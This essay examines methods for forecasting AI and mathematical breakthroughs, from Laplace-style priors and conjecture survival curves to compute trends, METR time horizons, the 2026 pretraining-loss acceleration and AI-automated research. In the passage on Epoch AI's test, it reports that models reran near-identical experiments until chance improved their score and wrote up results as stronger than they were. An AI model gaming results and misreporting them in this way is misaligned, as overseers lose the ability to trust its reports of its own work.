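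To keep the two definitions comparable, he sets the first-trial probability so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research and development from 1930 to 2014, would get the same forecast as before. AI had been growing at about 11% a year, judging by its published papers, so a calendar year of AI research contains about two and a half times as many trials as a year in a typical field. The 64 years to 2020 then count as roughly 159 ordinary years, and the 16 years to 2036 as another 40. The extra past failures lower the chance for each trial, but the extra future trials more than make up for it. The resulting chance by 2036 is 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%.

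The third definition uses *compute*, the number of calculations that go into developing an AI system. One trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount anyone has used for a single system. This definition raises the forecast further because the price of computing was falling and developers were spending more. Davidson assumed the price would fall a hundredfold between 2020 and 2036, and the most expensive system would cost either $100 million or $100 billion by then. He estimated the first-trial probability in several ways, some based on guesses about how much computation the human brain performs. He gave the two spending levels equal weight, and his central forecast was 15%.

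Part of that increase comes from counting failed attempts from a later date. If AGI needs at least as much computing power as a brain, then attempts before about 2000 could not have succeeded, and their failure is no evidence about later ones. Davidson gave this view half the weight in his compute forecast.

He combined the three definitions, set aside 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and got an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%. The weights have to change as failures accumulate, because 64 years without AGI are strong evidence against any rule that gave it a high chance of arriving early. Suppose someone in 1956 gave a 20% chance to AGI being impossible and put the rest on Laplace's rule. By 2020, the weight on "impossible" would have risen above 90%, and the forecast for 2036 would be under 2%. Replacing Laplace's first-trial probability of 50% with 1/100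 would raise the forecast to 6.3%, because the years of failure would be weaker evidence against that rule.

These figures date from early 2021, before ChatGPT. They deliberately ignore what AI systems could do, and Davidson offered them as a starting point to adjust with other evidence. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, the calendar-year version gives a 10/379, or 2.6%, chance that it will arrive in the ten years to 2036. That is more than a third lower than the original forecast, despite six years of very rapid progress, because the only changes the method takes into account are that six more years have passed without AGI and fewer remain until 2036.

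### Is a "first trial" meaningless?

Some critics reject treating inventions as a series of trials with the same chance of success. Nobody in ancient Greece could have made an electric light bulb, no matter how many people tried. By the early nineteenth century, inventors could produce electric light at great expense, and by Thomas Edison's time they had patented many kinds of bulb. The chance of success was zero for most of history, then rose steeply as the necessary materials and knowledge became available. These critics therefore think it makes no sense to ask about the chance of success on the "first trial", let alone to derive later chances from it.

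The trial model is sometimes reasonable. Edison, for example, tested thousands of plant materials for a filament, and each had a small chance of working. But that search took up only a short period near the end of the light bulb's development, after most of the obstacles were gone.

Davidson accepts that the model is unrealistic and makes three replies. One is to choose a later start time, after the hopeless early years. Another is to require several steps, each a separate achievement with its own first-trial probability. He adjusted these versions to give the same chance of success within the first century. The chance of AGI is then tiny in the early years, rises, and later declines slowly. The forecast chance of AGI by 2036 is 4.2% with one step, 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. It changes little because the model contains no information about how many steps are left, and after 64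 years only one might remain.

Davidson's third reply is that the method can work without trials. With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/300 is equivalent to a 50% chance of success within 299 years. A critic who finds the "first trial" meaningless can therefore choose a distribution of waiting times directly. He argues that any reasonable distribution with the same chance of success in the first century would change the forecast by less than a factor of two.

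I think this answers the complaint that the first trial is meaningless, but the light bulb example raises a harder problem, because people often know something about which steps remain, and that knowledge can outweigh everything else in the estimate. Under Laplace's rule, a single remaining step has a 20% chance of being completed by 2036. If someone knows that two independent steps remain, the chance of completing both is 4%, and with three steps the chance of completing all of them is 0.8%. Davidson's framework deliberately leaves out such knowledge, so it is most useful to people who have none.

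Others thought Davidson had moved too far from Laplace. In the comments on his forum post about the work, *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)* (2021), the forecaster Nuño Sempere pointed out that the Dartmouth researchers were wildly optimistic, and that after several decades it hardly matters whether a trial is a day or a year. He also suspected double counting, since people call AGI "highly ambitious" partly because researchers have failed to build it. Lowering the first-trial probability for that reason and then lowering the estimate again for the failures would use the same evidence twice.

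Davidson replied that the unit stops mattering only after Laplace's rule has strongly predicted AGI and been wrong. Even among the best examples of quick technical progress, he had found an average wait of more than 50 years. He conceded that his knowledge of the failures might have influenced his range and made it too low. Neither of them could appeal to a track record. Davidson left it to future research to collect the technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important and test the method on them.

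### How long mathematical conjectures wait

Mathematics offers a better test of a constant rate because it has many problems with known starting dates and a fairly clear standard for success. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes a list that the research group AI Impacts compiled from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated in 2020. The list records when each conjecture was proposed and when, if ever, it was settled.

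AI Impacts used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a method from medical statistics that makes use of unfinished cases. Averaging the waiting times of only the solved conjectures would give too short a figure, since the hardest ones are still open. For each length of time, the method calculates what share of the conjectures still open after that long were solved at that point. Multiplying the shares left unsolved at each point, up to a given number of years, gives the chance that a conjecture is still open after that many years.

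The resulting curve closely fits an exponential decline with a half-life of 117 years, which implies that an open conjecture has a constant chance of about 0.6%, or 1 in 170, of being resolved each year. At that rate, it has a 6% chance of being resolved within a decade and a 45% chance within a century, no matter how long it has already been open.

The good fit is a little suspicious. Conjectures differ in difficulty, and the easy ones should be solved first, so the rate should decline for those that remain. The growing number of mathematicians may have offset this decline, and biases in the list may also have hidden it. Bergal notes that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, and that very hard problems may become famous because they are hard. Also, few conjectures are old enough to determine the far end of the curve.

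Even if the list is accurate, it describes an average over centuries during which people did all the work.

### The mathematics of 2026

According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Google DeepMind had been trying to solve mathematical problems with AI since 2018, but the subject was niche in those early years. The article dates the turning point to the summer of 2025. In the months that followed, AI models solved more than half of the problems in First Proof, a test of research-level mathematics.

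Some of the early successes were existing solutions that LLMs had found. Many involved problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, and Scientific American reported that most of the help from LLMs amounted to a powerful literature search. A solution found in a forgotten paper dates from that paper, so a measure of the rate of discovery should exclude it. But in at least two cases, an LLM built an original and valid proof with little human input.

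More substantial results came in the middle of 2026. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* describes a problem that an AI solved on its own. The mathematician Thomas Bloom wrote at the time that similar successes would follow in many other areas over the coming months and years. According to the newsletter, his prediction came true two months later, on 10 July. The mathematician Timothy Gowers had once expected computers to revolutionise pure mathematics "during the next century". According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, he found in 2026 that OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Pro had twice solved, on the first attempt, a problem he had spent considerable time on.

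In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch. The company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had worked on about 4,000 problems. In November, a proof produced with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

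A forecaster relying on the constant rate would have given the Riemann hypothesis a 0.6% chance of being resolved in 2026. On its own, the proof is weaker evidence against a constant rate than this low probability suggests, because the hypothesis was one of six Millennium Prize Problems still open at the start of the year, each carrying a $1 million prize, and people would have been just as struck by a solution to any of the others. The chance that at least one of the six would be solved was 3.5%. The hypothesis's survival for 167 years was also unsurprising, since 37% of conjectures should last that long at the constant rate.

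The number of problems is much stronger evidence. At 0.6% a year, about 24 of 4,000 open problems should be solved in a year, and OpenAI reported solutions or progress on 372 at once. The comparison is rough, because progress is not a solution, and some of the 4,000 were probably obscure problems that few people had tried. But even if only a quarter of the 372 were full solutions, that would be 93, nearly four times the number expected in a year and too many to plausibly be due to chance.

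Methods based on past rates also respond slowly to such a change. Suppose a forecaster had seen 24 solutions a year for ten years and then 372 in the eleventh. The average would be 56 a year, far from both the old pace and the new one. Discarding the old data would be risky too. The model solved 372 problems, or 9% of those it tried, but these were presumably the easier ones, so a second attempt at the rest might do much worse.

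A better approach is to put some weight on a change of rate before it happens, much as Davidson spreads his weight over several rules. Suppose a forecaster is following 20 famous problems. She gives 95% to the old rate of 1 in 170 per problem per year and 5% to a rate ten times as high. If two of the problems are solved in a year, which is about 35 times as likely under the higher rate, her weight on that rate should rise from 5% to about 65%. With no weight on a change, she would have attributed the two solutions to luck. She can't work out from the dates of past solutions whether the initial weight should be 5% or 30%, so she needs evidence about what is changing in how people do the research.

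## Adding trends in computing power, data and performance

A count of past breakthroughs leaves out what made them possible. According to Time, progress in AI capabilities follows predictably from computing power, data and algorithms. Computing power and data are fairly easy to measure and often grow steadily. Algorithms are less useful for predicting breakthroughs, because the breakthrough is often a new algorithm itself.

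Trends in computing power or data can narrow the date of a breakthrough if the forecaster knows which technique will work, how much of the input it needs and how fast the supply is growing. AlexNet, for example, needed a large set of labelled photographs, and the ImageNet contest supplied 1.2 million of them from 2010. It also needed cheap, fast hardware. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained it for five to six days on two graphics cards of a model that Nvidia released in November 2010. Anyone who knew at the end of 2010 that a large neural network would win the contest could have dated the breakthrough to within a few years, but hardly anyone knew that, so most of the field could not have predicted it from these trends.

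If a technique needs R times as much computing as its developers can afford now, and the affordable amount grows by a factor of G each year, the wait is ln R / ln G years. Suppose R is 100. If budgets stay level and the price of computing halves every two years, G is 1.41 and the wait is 13 years. If budgets also double every year, G is 2.83 and the wait is 4.4 years. R is usually a guess. If it is wrong by a factor of ten, the date moves by 6.6 years in the first case and 2.2 in the second. Faster growth therefore reduces the effect of a wrong guess, as long as the growth continues.

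### Do techniques wait for hardware and data?

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the best-known forecasts of this kind. In *Mind Children* (1988) he estimated that matching the human brain would take about 10 trillion calculations a second, based on comparing the retina with robot vision programs that did similar work and scaling up to the whole brain. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. Both arrived early. Virginia Tech built such a supercomputer in 2003 for about $5 million, and by 2017 a $700 graphics card could do about 11 trillion operations a second. But nobody had programs that could make either machine do what a brain does.

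In a 1998 article, *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec raised his estimate of the required computing power tenfold. He still expected cheap machines to reach it in the 2020s, because computers were improving faster by then. He also argued that AI tends to improve at the same rate as its researchers' computers. By his account, researchers bought cheaper machines instead of more powerful ones from 1960 to 1990, and a typical AI program had about a million instructions per second throughout. One of his main examples was chess, where the same program plays better on a faster machine, but many problems benefit less from added speed. A hardware estimate like this is best read as a rough earliest date, though a more efficient algorithm could succeed sooner.

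The physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross made a similar argument about data. In *Datasets Over Algorithms*, a 2016 essay for the website Edge, he listed six AI breakthroughs and worked out how long each had come after its key algorithm and after its key data set. The last two rows of the table below are new cases, added to check whether his pattern holds. Both use the Transformer as the algorithm. Their data sets are Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that dates from 2008, and the Protein Data Bank, which opened in 1971.

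| Breakthrough | Years since algorithm | Years since data set |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition (1994) | 10 | 3 |
| Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess (1997) | 14 | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation (2005) | 17 | 0 |
| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!* (2011) | 20 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet recognises images (2014) | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's system plays Atari games (2015) | 23 | 2 |
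| *Average of these six* | *18* | *3* |
| AlphaFold 2 predicts protein shapes (2020) | 3 | 49 |
| ChatGPT (2022) | 5 | 14 |

With the two new cases, the averages become 15 years for algorithms and 10 for data sets, so most of the gap disappears. The gap between the medians is still large, at 15.5 years for algorithms and 3.5 for data sets. But the medians could easily change too, because they depend on someone's judgment of which algorithm and which data set were key in each case. Deep Blue's record of grandmaster games probably mattered less than its special chips, which examined about 200 million positions a second, and the comparison leaves out hardware.

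A large new data set is worth noticing, but Wissner-Gross's six cases don't show how likely a breakthrough is to follow, because he counted only successes. A forecaster also needs to know how many large data sets appeared without a breakthrough in the following three years. Causation may partly run the other way too, since researchers tend to build a data set when they think a problem is nearly ready to solve.

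The computer scientist Sara Hooker uses the term *hardware lottery* for cases where an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. Her main example in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) is neural networks. Graphics chips, developed for video games, happened to be good at the arithmetic that networks need. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, a group at Stanford trained one of similar size on three machines with graphics chips.

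The claim is hard to test, because an idea that would have succeeded on different hardware has no record of success. Hooker suggests capsule networks as one such idea, since they run slowly on current chips, but nobody knows whether they would do better than ordinary networks on chips that suited them. Google's researchers, by contrast, designed the Transformer to make good use of existing chips, and they trained their best version in three and a half days on eight of them. Many laboratories could have afforded that, so the Transformer didn't come sooner because nobody had thought of it.

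### How often progress jumps

Inputs such as computing power and data usually grow smoothly, so sudden jumps in performance would be rare if performance simply followed them. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for such jumps, or discontinuities, in the history of technology. It measures a jump by how many years earlier it came than the past trend predicted. For example, suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new machine reaches 800, the record has risen 200 units, or 100 years of progress, in five years, so the jump is 95 years.

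The group examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps equal to more than ten years of progress, spread across 20 of the trends. Of these, 39 exceeded a century. Many came from patchy data or trends that were hard to define. Only 14 of the largest were clear departures from a well-established trend, and ten events produced all 14. Nuclear weapons, for example, brought about 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per weight of explosive.

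The figures overstate how common jumps are, because AI Impacts went looking for them. It started from about ninety suggestions, many from readers answering questions on Facebook and Quora (AI Impacts, 2019). Even in this sample, a trend had only about a 0.1% chance per year, or 1% per decade, of a clear jump of more than a century's progress.

The size of a jump also depends on the measure and on the assumed shape of the earlier trend. Nuclear weapons, for example, did not clearly improve the cost-effectiveness of explosives. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a steeper curve that also fits the older ships.

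Neither AI case contained a ten-year jump. The rating of the best chess program rose without one from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet also fell short. The winning error rate in the ImageNet contest had fallen by 2.4 percentage points between 2010 and 2011, and AlexNet cut it by another 10.5. That is 4.4 years of progress in one year, or a jump of 3.4 years. Two earlier contests are very weak evidence of a trend, but AlexNet shows that a technique can transform a field without a very large jump in performance.

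Some jumps came with a lasting change in the rate of progress, which may matter more than the jump itself. In 1987 a new material raised the record temperature for superconductivity by 140 years' worth of progress. The record then rose by 5.7 degrees a year, compared with 0.41 before.

### Levels and techniques

The ratings of chess programs could rise smoothly while programmers kept changing how the programs worked. Forecasters can therefore often predict a level of performance without knowing which technique will reach it. Predicting the technique from the trend is much harder, because forecasters can't tell from a smooth curve whether the next gains will come from many small improvements or one large one.

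Someone who reasons only from known techniques can miss future progress altogether. One reader of the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, argued that pretraining, in which an LLM learns to predict text, had stopped yielding gains and that newer methods were levelling off too. The reader expected progress to plateau by the end of 2025 unless a new architecture took over. The discussion concerned the *time horizon*, a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes with a 50% success rate. METR's figures had been doubling about every seven months.

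The time horizon did not plateau. It rose from about an hour in March 2025 to up to 27 hours for public models by November 2026, measured on new, harder tasks, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Extending the old trend by 20 months would have given about seven hours, which is too low by a factor of nearly four but much closer than the forecast of a plateau. The time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months.

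*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the trend, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3, but that is only about four months of progress at the current pace, so it hardly matters for a forecast several years ahead.

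Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that in data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models, the difficulty of a task for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the early growth in time horizons came from this easy range, and a forecaster who extends the curve is assuming that no unusually hard range lies ahead.

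Researchers have also tried to find out how much progress came from a few techniques. They often measure gains in *compute efficiency*. A method that needs a tenth of the computing for the same result is a tenfold gain. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested innovations from 2012 to 2023 at small scale and could account for less than a hundredfold gain, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold. When they allowed some gains to grow with the size of the training run, they could explain a gain of nearly 7,000-fold. Most of it came from one change, replacing an older type of network, the LSTM, with the Transformer.

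The results are different for more recent years. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of model designs and public data sets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data brought a 12-fold gain and better designs a 3.7-fold gain, which multiply to about 44-fold in six years, or a doubling every 13 months. The comparison starts two years after the Transformer appeared, so it leaves out the largest change in design. Patel and Han add that the main value of newer designs may have been to make very large training runs possible, which experiments on small models can't show.

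That makes the next breakthrough harder to spot in advance. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a design that improves efficiency by 1.1 times in a small training run and by four times in one 100,000 times larger. A researcher who tried it on a small budget would probably drop it. The larger gain would appear only when someone could afford the large run, which is the kind of wait Moravec and Hooker had in mind.

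### When several people find the same thing

If timing depends on conditions, different people should often make the same discovery at about the same time. *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), by the sociologist Robert Merton, argued that they do. He and Elinor Barber studied 264 discoveries made independently by more than one person. Two people made 179 of them, three people made 51, and four or more made each of the rest. He thought that even discoveries with a single discoverer would often have been made by others too, had those scientists not dropped their projects when they heard that someone else had finished.

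Coincidence can also produce multiples, as the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton argued against Merton. Suppose a possible discovery attracts many independent attempts, each with a small chance of success, and on average μ of them succeed. The number of successes then follows a Poisson distribution, in which triple discoveries are μ/3 times as common as double ones. In Merton's counts that ratio is 0.285, so μ is about 0.85. This implies that, during the period in question, 21% of possible discoveries are made two or more times, 36% are made once, and 43% are not made at all. Merton's list over-represents famous cases, so these percentages are only illustrative, but they show that multiples are compatible with a large element of luck, even when conditions are right.

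"The same time" can also be a long time. The independent inventions of backpropagation were spread over more than a decade.

The refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 came much closer together. The hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, was that every algorithm for a logic puzzle called 3-SAT must take exponential time in the worst case. The puzzle is to set n true-or-false variables so that they satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of them. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ steps, and researchers had found algorithms that took about 1.31ⁿ, which is far better but still exponential. Many results about the difficulty of other problems relied on the hypothesis.

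On 26 October OpenAI released work in which its AI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). The computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the work came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic, a rival AI company, posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). One of its internal models had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input.

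Anthropic's model therefore had its algorithm ten days before OpenAI's release. At the historical rate for mathematical conjectures, the chance of settling a given problem in a given ten-day period is about 1 in 6,000, so a more likely explanation than coincidence is that both companies' models had recently become good enough. But the two discoveries were not independent in Merton's sense. The models had presumably learned from much the same literature, and both companies had seen AI making progress on other open problems, which gave them reason to try this one.

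Forecasters can learn more from the second discovery than from the first. Once one leading laboratory's model can do something, a rival's probably can too, or soon will. But forecasters could not have used the trends to predict that this particular hypothesis would be disproved. Theorists had built on it for years because they expected it to be true.

### The trend that broke in 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist released measurements of the company's *pretraining loss*, which tracks how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word or piece of a word that came next, so lower is better. A model that always gave the correct one a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. *Perplexity* is e raised to the power of the loss. In this example it is 2, which means the model is as uncertain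 as someone guessing a coin toss. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that tracking this measure is essential to understanding how AI advances.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022, then by 0.156 a year from February 2026, about seven times as fast.

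A forecaster using the old line in February would have expected a fall of less than 0.02 by November. The new line gives a fall of 0.12, which at the old rate would have taken more than five years, until about the middle of 2031. By AI Impacts' measure, the difference is a jump of between four and five years. That is too small to count as a discontinuity, but any forecast based on the old slope would still have been badly wrong.

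The ratio of seven is uncertain, and METR puts it between four and ten depending on how the lines are fitted, according to a Swedish news summary, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the sample of code was small and that the way OpenAI's models divide text into pieces had changed, which can affect the scores, but he thinks the acceleration is probably real. Anthropic has since published its own loss curve, which also steepened in 2026, though less sharply.

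The old line was unusual as well. Mowshowitz points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years' worth of human research at once and caught up on computing power. If so, the sensible trend to extend is the average over the whole period, about 0.05 a year, which is twice the old slope and a third of the new one. Anyone who extends the 2026 line into 2027 is assuming that this explanation is wrong.

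Pretraining loss also leaves out much of the improvement that comes after pretraining, when developers use reinforcement learning to teach a model to solve problems. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that loss can forecast a model's strength at the end of pretraining but is unaffected by reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models with about the same loss. GPT-4o scored 127 for capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Anyone watching only the loss would have missed the rise of *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

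Capability measures did detect it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index, which combines many tests, grew 90% faster from April 2024 than before. But results varied by test. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, a fourth measure, based on unusual programming tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

In 2026, by contrast, pretraining loss broke from its trend, but Techkoll reports that neither Epoch AI's capability index nor METR's own showed a matching break. METR's researchers suspect that some gains come from models making better use of long answers, which loss does not measure. So a forecaster who had tracked only loss would have been surprised in 2026, and one who had tracked only capability would have been surprised in 2024, though tracking both takes little effort.

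### Does AI research raise the hazard rate?

Neither explanation of the 2026 break requires AI to have done the research. If AI does take over much of the work, the hazard rate of a breakthrough could rise well above its historical levels. AI companies now publish figures on how much of the work AI does.

In October 2026, OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. These figures come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration* (2026). Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. METR also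 found in November that models usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation.

If all research consisted of tasks like these, the 46% at which the agents succeeded took no time, and people needed as long as before for the rest, research would go 1/0.54, or 1.85, times as fast. This overstates the speed-up, because people must also check the agents' work and decide what to try next. In a September post with the same title, OpenAI said that the overall pace of progress probably would not rise as fast as its measures of activity, because research has many bottlenecks.

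Epoch AI tested whether AI models could invent a new training method, one of the likely bottlenecks (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave each of two models 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time and asked for a technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. That technique lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes, and neither model being tested had seen the paper on it. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after a correction for how much Sol's method slowed down training. Fable 5's method did not help. Both models reran almost identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups made the results look stronger than they were.

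Two newer models also fell short, although they had probably been trained on the paper. They failed to carry out the idea fully, so coming up with it was not the only obstacle.

These results are compatible with OpenAI's, because a task that someone has already defined and cut down to a few hours is much easier than a whole project. The Epoch AI test is good evidence that AI could not reliably invent training methods in mid-2026. But it covers only one technique, and it will soon be out of date because both companies have since released stronger models.

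People also disagree about whether AI has already sped up progress. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the company has crossed it. She relies on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR had access to internal information. Outsiders can't fully check that assessment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also reports significant uncertainty about how to interpret the evidence.

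*nostalgebraist's Shortform* offers a rival explanation. OpenAI's capability trend roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when its agents were too weak to have been the cause, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic's acceleration may have come from the same switch to large-scale reinforcement learning, about a year later. I find this more persuasive as an explanation of the 2025 acceleration than as a reason to expect that research by AI agents will have no effect in future, because the agents have improved a great deal since then.

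A forecaster can handle the disagreement by weighting several rates. Suppose the hazard rate of a breakthrough has been 0.10 a year. The chance of at least one breakthrough in five years is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the sum of the five yearly rates.

| Effect of AI on the hazard rate | H over five years | Chance of a breakthrough | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 39% | 40% |
| One increase, to 1.85 times the old rate | 0.93 | 60% | 40% |
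| Doubles every year after the first | 3.10 | 95% | 20% |

The weighted chance is 59%, compared with 39% from past rates alone. With weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, it would be 51%. The weights are judgments that new evidence can change. The last row would deserve more weight if Anthropic's or OpenAI's capability trend steepened a second time with no new training method to explain it, or if a model passed a test like Epoch AI's on several techniques that were new to it.

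## Spotting a rising research topic early

Trends in computing power and performance rarely show which technique will matter next. Publication data sometimes does, but only after someone has published the technique. That can still be years before mass adoption, as it was for the Transformer and diffusion models. Forecasting that researchers will take up a published technique is much easier than forecasting its invention.

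Papers usually appear early in the life of a technology. *Detection, Analysis, and Prediction of Research Topics with Scientific Knowledge Graphs* (2021) found that 89.8% of topics emerged in academic papers before they emerged in patents. These topics appeared in papers an average of 6.7 years before they appeared in patents from industry, though the gap varied widely. However, counting papers misses methods that companies keep secret.

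### Four warning signs

Khanbayov and Kurban used their 80,814 conference papers to build an early-warning test. They started from five topics that had surged: Transformers, diffusion models, LLMs, and two techniques for reconstructing 3D scenes from images, called neural radiance fields and 3D Gaussian splatting. Each topic surged across several conferences one to three years after it first appeared in any numbers. The test flags a topic that meets all four of these criteria:

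1. *Recency*: it first reached three papers a year within the past three years.
2. *Acceleration*: its yearly count grew at least 2.5-fold in one of the last two years.
3. *Spread*: it appeared at three or more of the five conferences.
4. *Size*: it has between 5 and 300 papers a year, so it is neither negligible nor already established.

They applied these criteria to the 223 topics with at least ten papers in 2022. A topic "exploded" if its paper count in any year from 2023 to 2025 was at least three times its 2022 count.

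| | Exploded | Did not explode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 19 | 52 | 71 |
| Not flagged | 11 | 141 | 152 |
| Total | 30 | 193 | 223 |

Of the 71 topics the test flagged, 19 exploded, a precision of 27%. There were 30 topics that exploded in all, so the recall was 63%. A random pick of 71 of the 223 topics would include about 10 that exploded (71 × 30/223), so the test found about twice as many as expected by chance. If the topics were independent, fewer than one in a thousand random picks would include 19 or more.

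A flagged topic has a 27% chance of exploding, compared with 7% for an unflagged topic and 13% for topics overall. Using the flags improves forecasts only a little. Forecasting 13% for every topic would give a Brier score of 0.116 (lower is better), while forecasting 27% for flagged topics and 7% for the rest would give 0.108. Even that small improvement is optimistic, because those percentages come from the same test.

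Many of the false alarms were topics that had grown quickly and then levelled off. Federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data, peaked at 2.5 times its 2022 count. The misses included interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, which grew 4.4-fold. It failed the recency criterion because researchers had been publishing on it since before 2020. Neural networks would have failed that criterion in 2012 too, so it is badly suited to finding older topics that revive.

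### Problems with the test

Tripling is a less demanding standard than it sounds, because the five conferences together grew 2.27-fold, from 8,733 papers in 2022 to 19,800 in 2025. A topic that tripled over those three years therefore increased its share of papers only 1.3-fold. Diffusion models, by comparison, increased their share about sevenfold. The rule is also stricter for faster surges, because a topic that peaked in 2023 had to more than double its share to count. Khanbayov and Kurban write that a relative threshold avoids dependence on the growth of the field, but that would be true only if they measured shares instead of paper counts.

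Some of the topics that inspired the criteria also surged during the test period. Khanbayov and Kurban set the numerical thresholds using data up to 2021, but they decided what to measure knowing that LLMs and diffusion models had taken off, so the test is only partly out of sample. Their ranking also lists "large language model" and "large language models" as separate topics, and does the same for diffusion models. If all four labels were among the 19 hits, removing them would leave 15 hits out of 67 flags, or 22%, which is still nearly twice the base rate of 12%. These topics alone therefore don't explain the test's success.

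The comparison with chance may be too easy, though, because every flagged topic was small and new, and such topics triple more readily than large ones. A topic with 10 papers needs only 20 more to triple, compared with 1,000 more for a topic with 500. If 20% of all small, new topics exploded, 71 random picks from that group would give 14 hits instead of 10. Khanbayov and Kurban don't report that rate, or how well a single criterion, such as acceleration, would have done by itself. I would use the flags to decide which topics to read about, but I would not expect the 27% hit rate to stay that high under a stricter definition of a surge.

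### The flags for 2026 to 2028

Applied to the 2025 data, the criteria flag 126 topics. If the precision stays at 27%, about 34 of them will triple by 2028. Khanbayov and Kurban single out a few, including these:

| Topic | What it is | Papers in 2024 | Papers in 2025 | Needed to triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Models that work through a problem before answering | 47 | 216 | 648 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Reverse-engineering the workings of a neural network | 27 | 100 | 300 |
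| Retrieval-augmented generation | LLMs that look up documents before answering | 22 | 97 | 291 |
| Multimodal LLMs | LLMs that handle images or sound as well as text | 12 | 67 | 201 |
| LLM agents | LLMs that carry out tasks using software tools | 12 | 51 | 153 |
| State space models | A rival to the Transformer that copes more cheaply with long texts | 11 | 42 | 126 |
| World models | Models that predict how an environment will respond to an action | 10 | 40 | 120 |

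Khanbayov and Kurban expect reasoning to become dominant by 2026 or 2027, potentially with 500 or more papers a year. But 500 would be only 2.3 times the 2025 figure, too small an increase to meet the definition of an explosion, so the forecast could come true without the topic counting as a hit.

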